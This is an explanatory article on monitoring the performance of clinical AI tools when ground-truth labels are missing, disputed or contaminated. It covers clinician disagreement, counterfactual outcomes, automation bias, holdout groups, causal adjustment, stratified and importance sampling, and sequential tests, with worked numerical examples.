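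If the check that supplies the correct answer is harmless, researchers can carry it out on a random sample of people. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes screening children for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. Every child with a positive result had a full heart ultrasound, as did a random sample of those with a negative result. The researchers used statistical estimates for the children who did not have a full ultrasound.

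Even when a patient is checked, the correct answer may be incomplete. In colposcopy, a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument and takes a biopsy from whatever looks abnormal. *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+* points out that the doctor's impression therefore determines which tissue is biopsied, and the biopsy is later used to judge that impression. Testing an AI against the same biopsies has the same problem, because a lesion that looked normal to the doctor may never have been biopsied.

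### Disputed diagnoses

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, and definitions differ. An older one required an infection plus signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, while one from 2016 requires failing organs. An alert for a patient who has pneumonia and these signs but healthy organs is correct under the older definition and false under the newer one. Tuttle and colleagues found a PPV of 14.5% for the Epic Sepsis Model using one definition, and another could give a different figure for the same alerts.

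Doctors disagree even about the same patient. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, asked 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, to classify the same written cases. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called *kappa*, was 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

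Psychiatric diagnoses depend mostly on interviews and observation, and clinicians often disagree about some of them. In field trials for the fifth edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, pairs of clinicians interviewed the same patients separately. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports that their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major depression.

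Such low agreement limits how accurate an AI can appear. Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 20. By chance alone they would agree on 68 patients, so a kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 77. Most of these are patients whom neither thinks depressed. Of the 20 patients whom the first psychiatrist diagnoses, the second also diagnoses depression in only eight or nine. An AI that copied the first psychiatrist perfectly would therefore have a sensitivity of about 42% if the second supplied the labels.

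In such cases, accuracy can only mean agreement with a stated standard. A panel provides a steadier standard than one doctor's opinion. In the rheumatic heart disease study, at least two of seven experts read each ultrasound without knowing the screening results, and a third settled disagreements. Feng and colleagues describe similar care in updating a model that predicts delirium (acute confusion) in intensive care. The researchers had to consider whether assessors agreed with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and they kept the assessors from seeing the AI's predictions.

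A panel's verdict is still an opinion, so a hospital should compare the AI's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. If both kappas are about 0.3, the AI agrees with clinicians about as well as another doctor would. The hospital can also track the AI over time if it keeps the same definition and chooses assessors in the same way. Otherwise, the effect of a new panel member could be mistaken for drift in the AI.

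High agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, because experts can all miss what an image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the label was a human reading of the same image the AI analysed. The review also cites research on the jaws of people who had died, which compared X-rays with tissue under a microscope. Readers of a single X-ray film found 16% of the diseased roots, while readers of three-dimensional scans found 89%. An AI that matched the film readers exactly would score 100% against their labels but miss about five in six diseased roots. Examining tissue under a microscope would give more reliable labels, but dentists can't remove the root of every patient's tooth to do it.

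### Treatment advice and the outcome nobody sees

Suppose an AI recommends drug A for a patient with depression, her doctor prescribes it, and she recovers. Her recovery doesn't show that the advice was correct, because she might have recovered just as well on drug B. If she stays ill, that doesn't show the advice was wrong either, because drug B might have failed too. Her outcome on the drug she didn't take is called *counterfactual*, and unlike the findings in an unread scan, nobody can obtain it, whatever the budget.

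A randomised trial can't supply it either, though it can answer a related question. Suppose a large trial finds that 70% of patients recover on A and 60% on B. Drug A is better by ten points on average, but two very different situations would produce this result:

| Patients who would recover | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| On either drug | 60% | 30% |
| Only on A | 10% | 40% |
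| Only on B | 0% | 30% |
| On neither | 30% | 0% |

An AI that recommended A to everybody would never deprive a patient of recovery in the first situation, but it would give the wrong drug to 30% of patients in the second. The trial's results are the same in both, so enrolling more patients wouldn't show which situation is the real one. For this kind of advice, it is impossible in principle to measure what share of individual recommendations were right.

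A hospital can measure whether patients do better on average when their doctors receive the AI's advice. The MASAI trial did this by randomly assigning women to two groups. This made the groups alike, so nobody had to know what would have happened to a particular woman in the other group. But the trial required more than 100,000 women, and a hospital can't repeat such a trial for every software update.

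A smaller experiment would be to withhold the AI's predictions from the doctors of a random subset of patients. Feng and colleagues consider this the best statistical approach when doctors act on the AI's output and so may change the outcome, but they say its ethics need examination. The alternative to an experiment is to compare similar patients in the hospital's records who received different treatments, which assumes that the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices. If doctors gave drug B mainly to sicker patients and the records don't show how sick they were, drug A will look better than it is. For continuous monitoring, such assumptions have to hold the whole time.

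In screening, too, the right answer can depend on what would have happened without treatment, even after a biopsy. In the German study, radiologists using the AI found 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. Only some of these would have become dangerous. The biopsy confirms that the AI was right about the cells, but once a surgeon has removed them, nobody can find out whether that patient needed the operation. Eisemann and colleagues hope to learn more about the overall balance between dangerous and harmless cases by tracking how many women later develop cancer after their radiologists rejected the AI's alert.

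The obstacles to obtaining an answer therefore differ in kind:

| Missing answer | Obstacle | Can anyone obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does an unflagged head scan show a bleed? | Radiologists' time | Yes, usually, at a cost |
| Did screening miss a cancer? | A wait of years, and incomplete records | Often, but late |
| Is a nodule that surgeons left in place cancerous? | Unneeded surgery would be unethical | Partly, through follow-up |
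| Does a patient have depression? | Clinicians disagree, and no test settles it | Only relative to a stated standard |
| Would the other treatment have worked better for this patient? | The patient took only one | No, though a trial can compare averages |

Some of these limits depend on the circumstances. A hospital can ethically assign treatments at random while doctors don't know which is better, but not once good evidence favours one of them. For a stable, long-lasting condition such as chronic pain, a patient can take two drugs in turn, which comes close to revealing the outcome of each. That is impossible with an operation, or with any disease that the first treatment cures.

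## What happens when the AI changes the answer it is checked against?

An answer can look correct and arrive on time for every patient but still be a poor check on the AI if the AI helped to produce it. In *label contamination*, the AI's output changes the outcome or human judgement that later serves as its label. For example, an alert may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, which tends to make a good system look bad. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark on a scan may also lean towards it in the report, which makes a bad system look good.

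### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A hypothetical tool warns staff when a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate if nobody intervened. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
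|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, stay stable | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stay stable | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| PPV | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 200, or 20% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but the 40 patients whom treatment saved now count as false alarms, so the tool appears worse as treatment improves. If treatment saved 90% of the 80, the observed sensitivity would be 29% and the PPV 4%. Worse care would make the tool appear better. If overworked staff ignored half of the alerts, the observed sensitivity would rise from 67% to 75% and the PPV from 20% to 30%.

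Some real alerts seem to change outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) give the example of TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner, and organ failure and deaths in hospital fell. A hospital that compared TREWS's predictions with what then happened would find fewer cases of shock than predicted.

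"Correcting" the error could do harm. In the ward example, the flagged patients had an average risk of 40%, but only 20% deteriorated. If the hospital retrained the tool on these results, it would rate such patients as fairly safe and might stop flagging them. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular risk. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to people with high scores, so a new score fitted to those people's outcomes would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

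A prediction can also help to bring about the event it predicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences* that if a model predicts a patient will die and doctors therefore offer palliative instead of curative care, the patient may die partly for that reason. The prediction then counts as correct. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) mention a milder case in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, in which emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient whom an AI has rated as likely to come back.

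### When the person supplying the label has seen the AI's answer

A radiologist's signed report is a convenient answer to check the AI against, but the radiologist has often seen the AI's marks before signing it. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how much such marks sway readers. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a normal loop in a vessel. The readers did not know the purpose of the study, and the researchers had first shown them five correct AI findings to build their trust in the AI.

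The three least experienced readers had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. Without the AI, they rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal 19 times out of 30, and with it only 7 times. With the AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. For three more experienced radiologists, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for three specialists they stayed at 19. With only three readers in each group, the study can't show that specialists are unaffected.

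The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, whose sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. A hospital that hid the AI's marks to get independent labels might therefore get worse readings. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so an order for another scan is weak evidence that the radiologist agreed with the AI.

Experience protected radiologists less in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,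 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the effect of a real product could be larger or smaller.

Even a modest effect of this kind would distort monitoring. In the head-CT example, 95 of the tool's 185 monthly flags are false alarms. If the radiologist were swayed by the flags and reported bleeds on 19 of those 95 scans, the measured PPV would be 59% (109 of 185) instead of 49% (90 of 185).

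Readers can also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check mammograms of 220 women on which an AI or another radiologist had already marked suspicious areas. The first reader was wrong in 446 of the 1,760 readings, and the second reader did not correct 233 of those errors. For equally wrong first readings, the odds of a correction were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Telling the second readers whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Some of the 233 errors may have been hard for anyone to catch, but a second reading is not an independent label if it changes with what the reader knows about the first.

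The influence may also change over time. In the British chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues asked eight readers to accept or reject an AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one hospital trust. At the other, it rose from roughly 70% to 83%, according to the study's statistical model, although no single reader's change crossed the control limits. The readers there fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, while those at the first trust had time set aside. Without correct answers, nobody can tell whether the second group had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it. If a hospital had used their verdicts as labels, the AI would have appeared to improve, although the vendors made no updates during the study.

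### Running the AI silently

The available remedies protect against different kinds of contamination, and different people bear the cost:

| Remedy | Corrects for treatment? | Corrects for a swayed reader? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Yes | Yes | Patients go without the AI's help |
| Withholding alerts from a random group | Yes | Yes, if the reader in that group never sees the output | Some patients go without the AI's help |
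| Blinded second reading | No | Yes | Clinicians' time |
| Causal adjustment | Only if its assumptions hold | No | Statisticians' time and detailed records |

In *silent running*, nobody sees the AI's output, so neither the patients' outcomes nor the radiologists' reports depend on it. For the ward tool, measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five points takes 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 patients who deteriorate. With 100 such patients per 1,000, a silent run would need about 2,460 patients. If the alerts work as well as in the example, they would have saved about 98 patients during that run. A silent run before launch takes nothing away from patients, and nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. Switching the alerts off for everyone is much harder to defend once they have been shown to help.

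A silent run before launch gives a baseline, but it goes out of date as patients and equipment change. The hospital can later run a new version silently alongside the old one, but staff will still be acting on the old version's alerts. If both versions flag the same patient and treatment prevents the event, the new version's alert is wrongly counted as a false alarm.

### Blinded second reading

For images, a hospital can keep using the AI while a second radiologist reads a sample of scans without seeing the AI's output or the first report. In *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), who work for a company that sells AI monitoring, call such parallel, blinded labelling ideal but impractical, and propose comparing several AIs instead.

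The main requirement is radiologists' time. Measuring the head-CT tool's sensitivity would take the 139 hours calculated earlier, and the hospital could no longer shorten that by using the signed reports. A smaller check could at least show whether the reports are biased towards the AI's answers. If the radiologist confirmed 109 flags in a month, 19 of them wrongly, a blinded reader could review all 109 in five and a half hours. An accurate reader would reject about 19, and by repeating the check every few months, the hospital could see whether that number was growing.

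Hiding the AI's output takes some technical work. The chest X-ray products that Luis and colleagues used saved their findings as extra images, which showed readers whose software it was. Somebody would have to remove such images from the file before a blinded reading. The reader also shouldn't know that the sample consists of flagged scans, since that would give away the AI's answer.

Alternatively, the first radiologist could record a verdict before opening the AI's output. This requires no second reader, but it gives up some of the time the AI saves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the average reading took 179 seconds without the AI and 136 with it, so reading 2,000 scans a month unaided would take an extra 24 hours. The verdict might not be fully independent either, because radiologists who know that an AI will check the scan may look less carefully, as participants in the experiment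 warned.

Blinding can't undo the effect of treatment. If a patient was treated after an alert and stayed stable, a second doctor can't tell from her notes whether she would have deteriorated without the treatment.

### Withholding alerts from a random group

A hospital can randomly choose a *holdout group* of patients, record the AI's predictions for them and show them to nobody. The hospital can then learn what happens without alerts while most patients still benefit from them. Patients in the holdout group still get ordinary care, and staff can still notice if they are getting worse.

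If the hospital withholds alerts from 10% of patients, the holdout group includes 100 of every 1,000 patients, and about 10 of those 100 deteriorate. Collecting 246 such events takes about 24,600 patients, or about two years at a hospital with 1,000 ward patients a month.

Withholding alerts from a larger share of patients would be faster but would not reduce the harm. At 50%, the hospital would need only 4,920 patients in all, but 2,460 of them would still go without alerts. Either way, about 98 patients whom an alert could have saved would deteriorate.

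A more efficient design withholds only some of the alerts and uses data from every patient. The tool sends no alerts for patients it doesn't flag, so the hospital can count the tool's misses among all of them. It needs the holdout group only to learn how often flagged patients deteriorate without an alert. If the hospital withholds one alert in ten and counts each of those patients ten times, like the weighted scans in the correction for verification bias, it could estimate sensitivity to within about five points from roughly 5,000 patients. It would withhold about 100 alerts, which would lead to about 20 preventable deteriorations instead of 98. This assumes that staff don't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would change the care of unflagged patients too.

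Before committing to a permanent holdout group, a hospital may want to know whether its alerts change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. In a hospital this would mean raising alerts for healthy patients, but their formula also works for a comparison of flagged patients with and without an alert. If *a* and *b* are the shares who have the event in the two groups, the minimum number in each group is:

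n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If the share is 40% without an alert and 20% with one, the formula gives a minimum of 41 patients per group. A study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, so roughly 80 per group would be safer. If alerts reduced the share only from 40% to 36%, the minimum would be about 1,130 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call situations with too few cases to detect an effect *regions of indistinguishability*. A small hospital could easily be in one, so finding no difference would not prove that its labels are uncontaminated.

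Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large a holdout group should be when its purpose is to refit a risk score. They write the total harm to N patients as:

total harm = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here *n* is the size of the holdout group, k₁ is the average harm to a patient whose doctor has no score, and k₂(n) is the average harm when doctors use a score fitted to *n* patients. Each extra holdout patient adds the same expected harm but improves the score by less than the one before, so the total harm is lowest at some holdout size.

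They applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure and that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, the best holdout group was 10,271 of 400,000 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% range of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. They recommend using the larger group when in doubt, because a score fitted to too few patients can do more harm than holding out a few too many. The calculation used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a figure to copy.

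A holdout group chosen for refitting the score may also be useful for monitoring it. At the rates in the paper, 10,271 women would include about 230 cases of pre-eclampsia, close to the 246 events in the ward example. Doctors could spoil either use by learning which patients the score tends to flag and applying that knowledge to women in the holdout group. Assigning some doctors only to holdout patients would prevent this, though the two groups of doctors might then differ in skill.

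### Is it ethical to withhold the alerts?

The main objection is that a hospital would knowingly deprive some patients of a warning that could help them. In the ward example, producing one estimate means allowing between 20 and 98 preventable deteriorations, and the patients who suffer them gain nothing from it. The objection is strongest for a system such as TREWS, whose alerts appear to save lives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings every patient must get a score, and that hospitals there will have to use a less accurate one.

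But they argue that refusing to use a holdout group can be unethical too. If nobody can measure how the score performs when it isn't influencing care, its errors affect everyone, whereas a holdout group limits the harm to a few. Suppose the ward tool's true sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, so that treatment saved 30 patients per 1,000 instead of 40. After 2,000 patients, the undetected decline would have caused as many deteriorations as the economical design, and after 9,800, as many as the full holdout group.

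This comparison favours withholding the tool only if the tool is likely to get worse, the holdout group would reveal the decline in time, and the hospital would then repair or withdraw the tool. An estimate that takes two years may come too late. The case for withholding also depends on there being no harmless way to detect the decline, but for a tool that reads images, blinded second reading would often detect it.

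Withholding alerts is easier to justify when their benefit is still uncertain, because the holdout group then also serves as a trial of whether they help. It is also easier to justify when the predicted event isn't life-threatening and doctors usually manage well without the AI. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as examples.

### Adjusting for treatment without withholding anything

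Hospitals can't simply use the flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat as a holdout group, because the doctors usually had a reason, such as that the patient looked well. *Causal adjustment* is a way of trying to correct for such choices by calculation.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show how a hospital can monitor an AI using only patients who received standard care. Most of these patients have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate or AUROC would be misleading. The hospital has to compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether the share who have the predicted event changes over time. The method works under either of two assumptions.

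One assumption is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk and recorded characteristics, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to who would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose the tool gives 200 patients a risk of 40% and doctors treat half of them. If the tool is right and the assumption holds, about 40 of the 100 untreated patients will deteriorate. If the doctors can tell at the bedside who is sicker and treat those patients, perhaps only 30 of the untreated patients will deteriorate, and the hospital will wrongly conclude that the tool overestimates the risk.

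The other assumption allows for such hidden reasons as long as their effect stays constant. The hospital takes 30 as its baseline and looks for a change. It can't tell whether the original 40% was right, but it can notice if the tool gets worse. The assumption fails if doctors change how they choose, for instance because they lose faith in the AI and rely more on their own impressions. In the worst case that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated, doctors changed how they chose just as the tool got worse, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

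Too much trust in the AI also makes monitoring harder. In another simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. Few high-risk patients remained untreated, so the method was slow to detect a change that mainly affected them.

The researchers tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated and monitored the rest. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested the change had begun in May. By then the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs. The chart could not show which of these was responsible. The alarm could also have been false, since the team had set the chart to accept a 20% risk of a false alarm.

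Another approach gives more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat. If doctors treat three-quarters of a certain kind of patient, each untreated one counts four times. This requires every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated, which is less often true the more closely doctors follow an accurate AI. The hospital also needs a period after launch to learn how doctors respond to the AI before monitoring can begin.

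Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared such methods in simulations of a tool that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a high predicted risk by booking an early follow-up appointment. A chart that didn't account for the effect of these appointments was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline and sometimes among the slowest. Assigning appointments at random helped only when the risk changed among patients who received one. When the risk changed among patients who didn't, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer of them to observe.

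The most powerful of the adjusted methods looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, and it worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data. A hospital may therefore not need to withhold care to detect a decline in the AI's performance. But the simulated doctors based their decisions only on information the method could use. Real doctors also act on things they never write down, and a hospital can't check from its records how much that affects the method's results.

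## Can a hospital learn as much from fewer human checks?

A radiologist needs 100 hours to read a month's 2,000 head scans at three minutes each, and spends most of that time on unflagged scans that show no bleed. If the hospital had a way to identify the scans the tool probably got wrong, the radiologist could read those and only a few of the rest. The hospital could still estimate the tool's sensitivity, with a margin of error, as long as it knew each scan's chance of being selected.

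### Reading the suspicious scans first

Suppose a second program searches the 1,815 unflagged scans and marks the 100 that look most like missed bleeds. Suppose also that these include nine of the ten misses. The radiologist reads all the flagged scans, the 100 marked scans and a random 200 of the remaining scans.

| Group | Scans | Bleeds | Scans read | Each scan read counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
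| Flagged by the AI | 185 | 90 | 185 | 1 |
| Marked by the second program | 100 | 9 | 100 | 1 |
| Neither | 1,715 | 1 | 200 | 8.6 |

The radiologist then reads 485 scans, which takes about 24 hours instead of 100. In this method, called *stratified sampling*, the hospital divides its cases into groups, or strata, and samples each group at its own rate. It then weights the scans as in the correction for verification bias. The radiologist reads 200 of the 1,715 scans in the last group, so each one read counts as about 8.6 scans.

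The estimated sensitivity can shift by seven points depending on whether the sample includes the one missed bleed that the second program didn't mark. In about 88% of months, the sample leaves it out, so the hospital counts 99 bleeds and estimates a sensitivity of 91%. In the other 12%, the radiologist finds it and it counts as 8.6 bleeds, which raises the total to 107.6 and lowers the estimated sensitivity to 84%. The estimated number of bleeds is still right on average.

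Even so, the design is much better than spending the same 24 hours without the second program. The margins below are approximate and include chance variation in which bleeds the tool misses in a given month.

| What the radiologist reads | Hours | Margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 scans | 100 | 6 points |
| 185 flagged scans and 300 random others | 24 | 14 points |
| 185 flagged scans, 100 marked scans and 200 random others | 24 | 8 points |

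To reach a margin of five points, the hospital would need about 56 hours of reading with the second program, compared with 139 hours for purely random scans. But the sampling doesn't make bleeds any more common, so the hospital would still have to wait for enough of them to occur, and it would need 2.3 months of scans instead of 1.4.

The eight-point margin also depends on the second program continuing to find nine misses in ten. If it found only five in ten, the margin would be about 12 points, hardly better than without the program. One month's results can't show which rate is right. Even when the random 200 scans show no bleed, there could be as many as 24 missed bleeds among the 1,715, which would put the sensitivity at 73%. Those 200 scans are still worth reading every month, even though they usually turn up nothing. Without them, if the second program found only five misses in ten,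 the hospital would keep reporting a sensitivity of 95% and never learn that it was wrong.

### Weights in real chart reviews

Researchers who search patient records by computer have used such designs for years. Their algorithms are often simple rules, but checking them poses the same problem as checking an AI. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong the results can be when reviewers choose extra charts from flagged patients and then forget to apply the weights that correct for this.

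In an invented example from Bhasin and colleagues, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged charts and find the disease in 49 of the flagged charts and 3 of the unflagged ones. Without weights, the sensitivity is 49 of 52, or 94%. But each flagged chart reviewed represents two patients and each unflagged chart represents 20, so the proper estimate is 98 of 158, or 62%. Bhasin and colleagues give a range of 55% to 68%, which is too narrow for an estimate that depends so heavily on three unflagged charts. If reviewers had found the disease in two unflagged charts instead of three, the estimate would have been 71%. The standard formula for this kind of correction gives a range of roughly 35% to 83%.

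A real review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had the same weakness. In *Validation of Algorithms Used to Identify Red Blood Cell Transfusion Related Admissions* (2019), Peters, Hansen and colleagues wanted to find hospital admissions in which patients with kidney failure needed blood for anaemia. They used 533 charts to represent 26,672 admissions, 98% fewer than checking every admission would require. The estimated sensitivity was 83.5%, with a range of 67.9% to 92.4%.

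Only 63 of those charts came from the 21,983 admissions with neither anaemia nor a transfusion on record, so each represented about 349 admissions. The published percentages imply that the reviewers found no missed case among the 63. One missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to about 59%, well below the reported range. Peters and colleagues calculated that range by repeatedly resampling their charts, which can't produce a missed case in this group if the reviewers found none.

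The team also lost some of its work by changing the rules partway through. After studying an early batch of 225 charts, it excluded more patients whose anaemia had other causes, so 142 of the 675 charts set aside for the final test no longer qualified. A hospital should therefore use a small batch to settle what counts as an error before it pays for the main review.

Reviewers can also look for errors among cases close to the algorithm's cutoff. *Validation of electronic health record-based International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis bleeding algorithms* describes a review of 433 charts in a US health system. The review included 133 patients whom the algorithms had classed as not bleeding. Half of these were borderline, with some relevant diagnosis codes but too few to be classed as bleeding.

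### Letting the AI's score set the chances

Many AIs produce a score, which can serve the same purpose as the second program. A scan scoring just below the threshold is more likely to be a missed bleed than one scoring near zero. *Importance sampling* sets each case's chance of being selected according to how likely it is to be an error, then weights the selected cases to correct for their unequal chances.

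*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a related design outside medicine, with a model that searches police crash reports for pregnant victims. People read 407 reports, drawn heavily from those where the model's probability was ambiguous, plus a random sample of those where it was confident. Only about one report in a thousand was a true case, and one chance observation could change the estimated rate for a single year severalfold.

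The labour saved varies widely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a combination of groups and scores on six datasets. The table shows efficiency relative to random sampling. A value of 2 means half the average squared error, so random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same precision.

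| Data | AI's error rate | Labels | Scores alone | Groups and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (large set) | 1.0% | 100 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Handwritten digits (small set) | 3.8% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit card defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Unnamed company data | 0.4% | 500 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

The largest savings came where errors were rare and the score predicted them well. On the breast cancer data, the only medical dataset, using scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling. The combination made 50 labels as useful as about 80, but that dataset had only 285 test cases and seven errors. The figures also come from selected settings, and a hospital couldn't know in advance which setting would suit its AI.

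A trial batch can help to choose the settings if it is large enough. *Improving optimal subsampling through stratification* (2025) compared several sampling designs on records from an HIV clinic, where 6% of patients had the outcome of interest. Among the designs that relied on error-prone records and a trial batch, stratified sampling was the most efficient when the batch contained 100 or 125 patients. With 75, it was less efficient than a simpler design.

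### Choosing each case in the light of the last

In *active testing*, a program uses the results so far to choose the next case to check. If the first few checks reveal several missed subdural bleeds, it will send the radiologist more scans of that kind. *Active Testing* (2021), which introduced the framework, warns that using the model under test to choose the cases biases the sample, so the estimate has to be corrected for that bias.

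The head-CT example shows how large the bias can be. If the radiologist read only the 100 marked scans and found nine bleeds, applying that 9% miss rate to all 1,815 unflagged scans would suggest 163 missed bleeds and a sensitivity of 36%. Ignoring the unread scans would give a sensitivity of 91%. Neither calculation would reveal a bleed that the tool missed with complete confidence, because nobody would read that scan.

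The remedy is again to weight the cases, but the chances now change with every choice. The usual weight for the case chosen at step *m* is:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here *N* is the number of available cases, *M* is the total number the hospital will check, and *q* is the chance this case had of being chosen at that step. A case with the same chance as every other remaining case gets a weight of 1. The weight is lower for a case that was more likely to be chosen and higher for one that was less likely. The estimated error rate is the total weight of the errors found, divided by *M*. Every case must have some chance of being chosen, so the program makes a small share of its choices at random.

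Good weights keep the estimate right on average, but they don't guarantee precision. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, ran 1,000 trials on each of several datasets, with 500 labels per trial. On two sets of everyday photographs, plain random sampling was more accurate than standard active testing, probably because the program guessed poorly where the errors were. The program had given some errors too small a chance of selection, so they carried very large weights when they were selected. Adding a second model's predictions to the calculation largely solved the problem.

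Active testing is also awkward to organise, because a radiologist would have to return each answer, or at least each batch of answers, before the program could select more scans. The fixed design with 485 scans needs only a list at the end of the month.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A hospital can also use fewer labels by stopping early. *Sequential tests* make this possible because they let the hospital check the results repeatedly without the extra false alarms this would cause in an ordinary test. Thinking of such a test as a bet makes it easier to understand.

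The hospital starts with one imaginary pound and bets that the head-CT tool now misses 20% of bleeds instead of the usual 10%. Every missed bleed doubles the money (0.2 / 0.1), and every bleed the tool catches multiplies it by 0.89 (0.8 / 0.9). If the miss rate is still 10%, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sets out the rule that makes this useful, known as Ville's inequality:

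chance that the money ever reaches *c* pounds ≤ 1 / c

If the hospital raises the alarm at £20, the risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if somebody looks at the amount after every scan for years.

The price is a slightly stricter test at any given moment. After 69 bleeds, the bet needs 14 misses to raise the alarm, while a single planned test needs 12. In return, the hospital can stop early when the tool has become much worse:

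| New sensitivity | Bleeds needed for a single test | Average bleeds before the bet reaches £20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69 if planned for a fall to 80% | About 26 |
| 80% | 69 | A little over 70 |
| 85% | 253 if planned for this fall | More than 800 |

If it takes one hour of reading to find each bleed, the alarm for the largest fall would come after about 26 hours of reading instead of 69. But the bet is very slow to detect a fall smaller than the one it was designed for. It also loses money while the tool is working well. After 100 bleeds at the usual miss rate, the pound has shrunk to about three pence, and a fall to 80% would then take over 150 bleeds to detect.

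*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its test sets the size of each bet from the results so far and divides the money among bets that start at different times, so that some is left when the trouble begins. The auditor may choose cases in any way and stop at any point.

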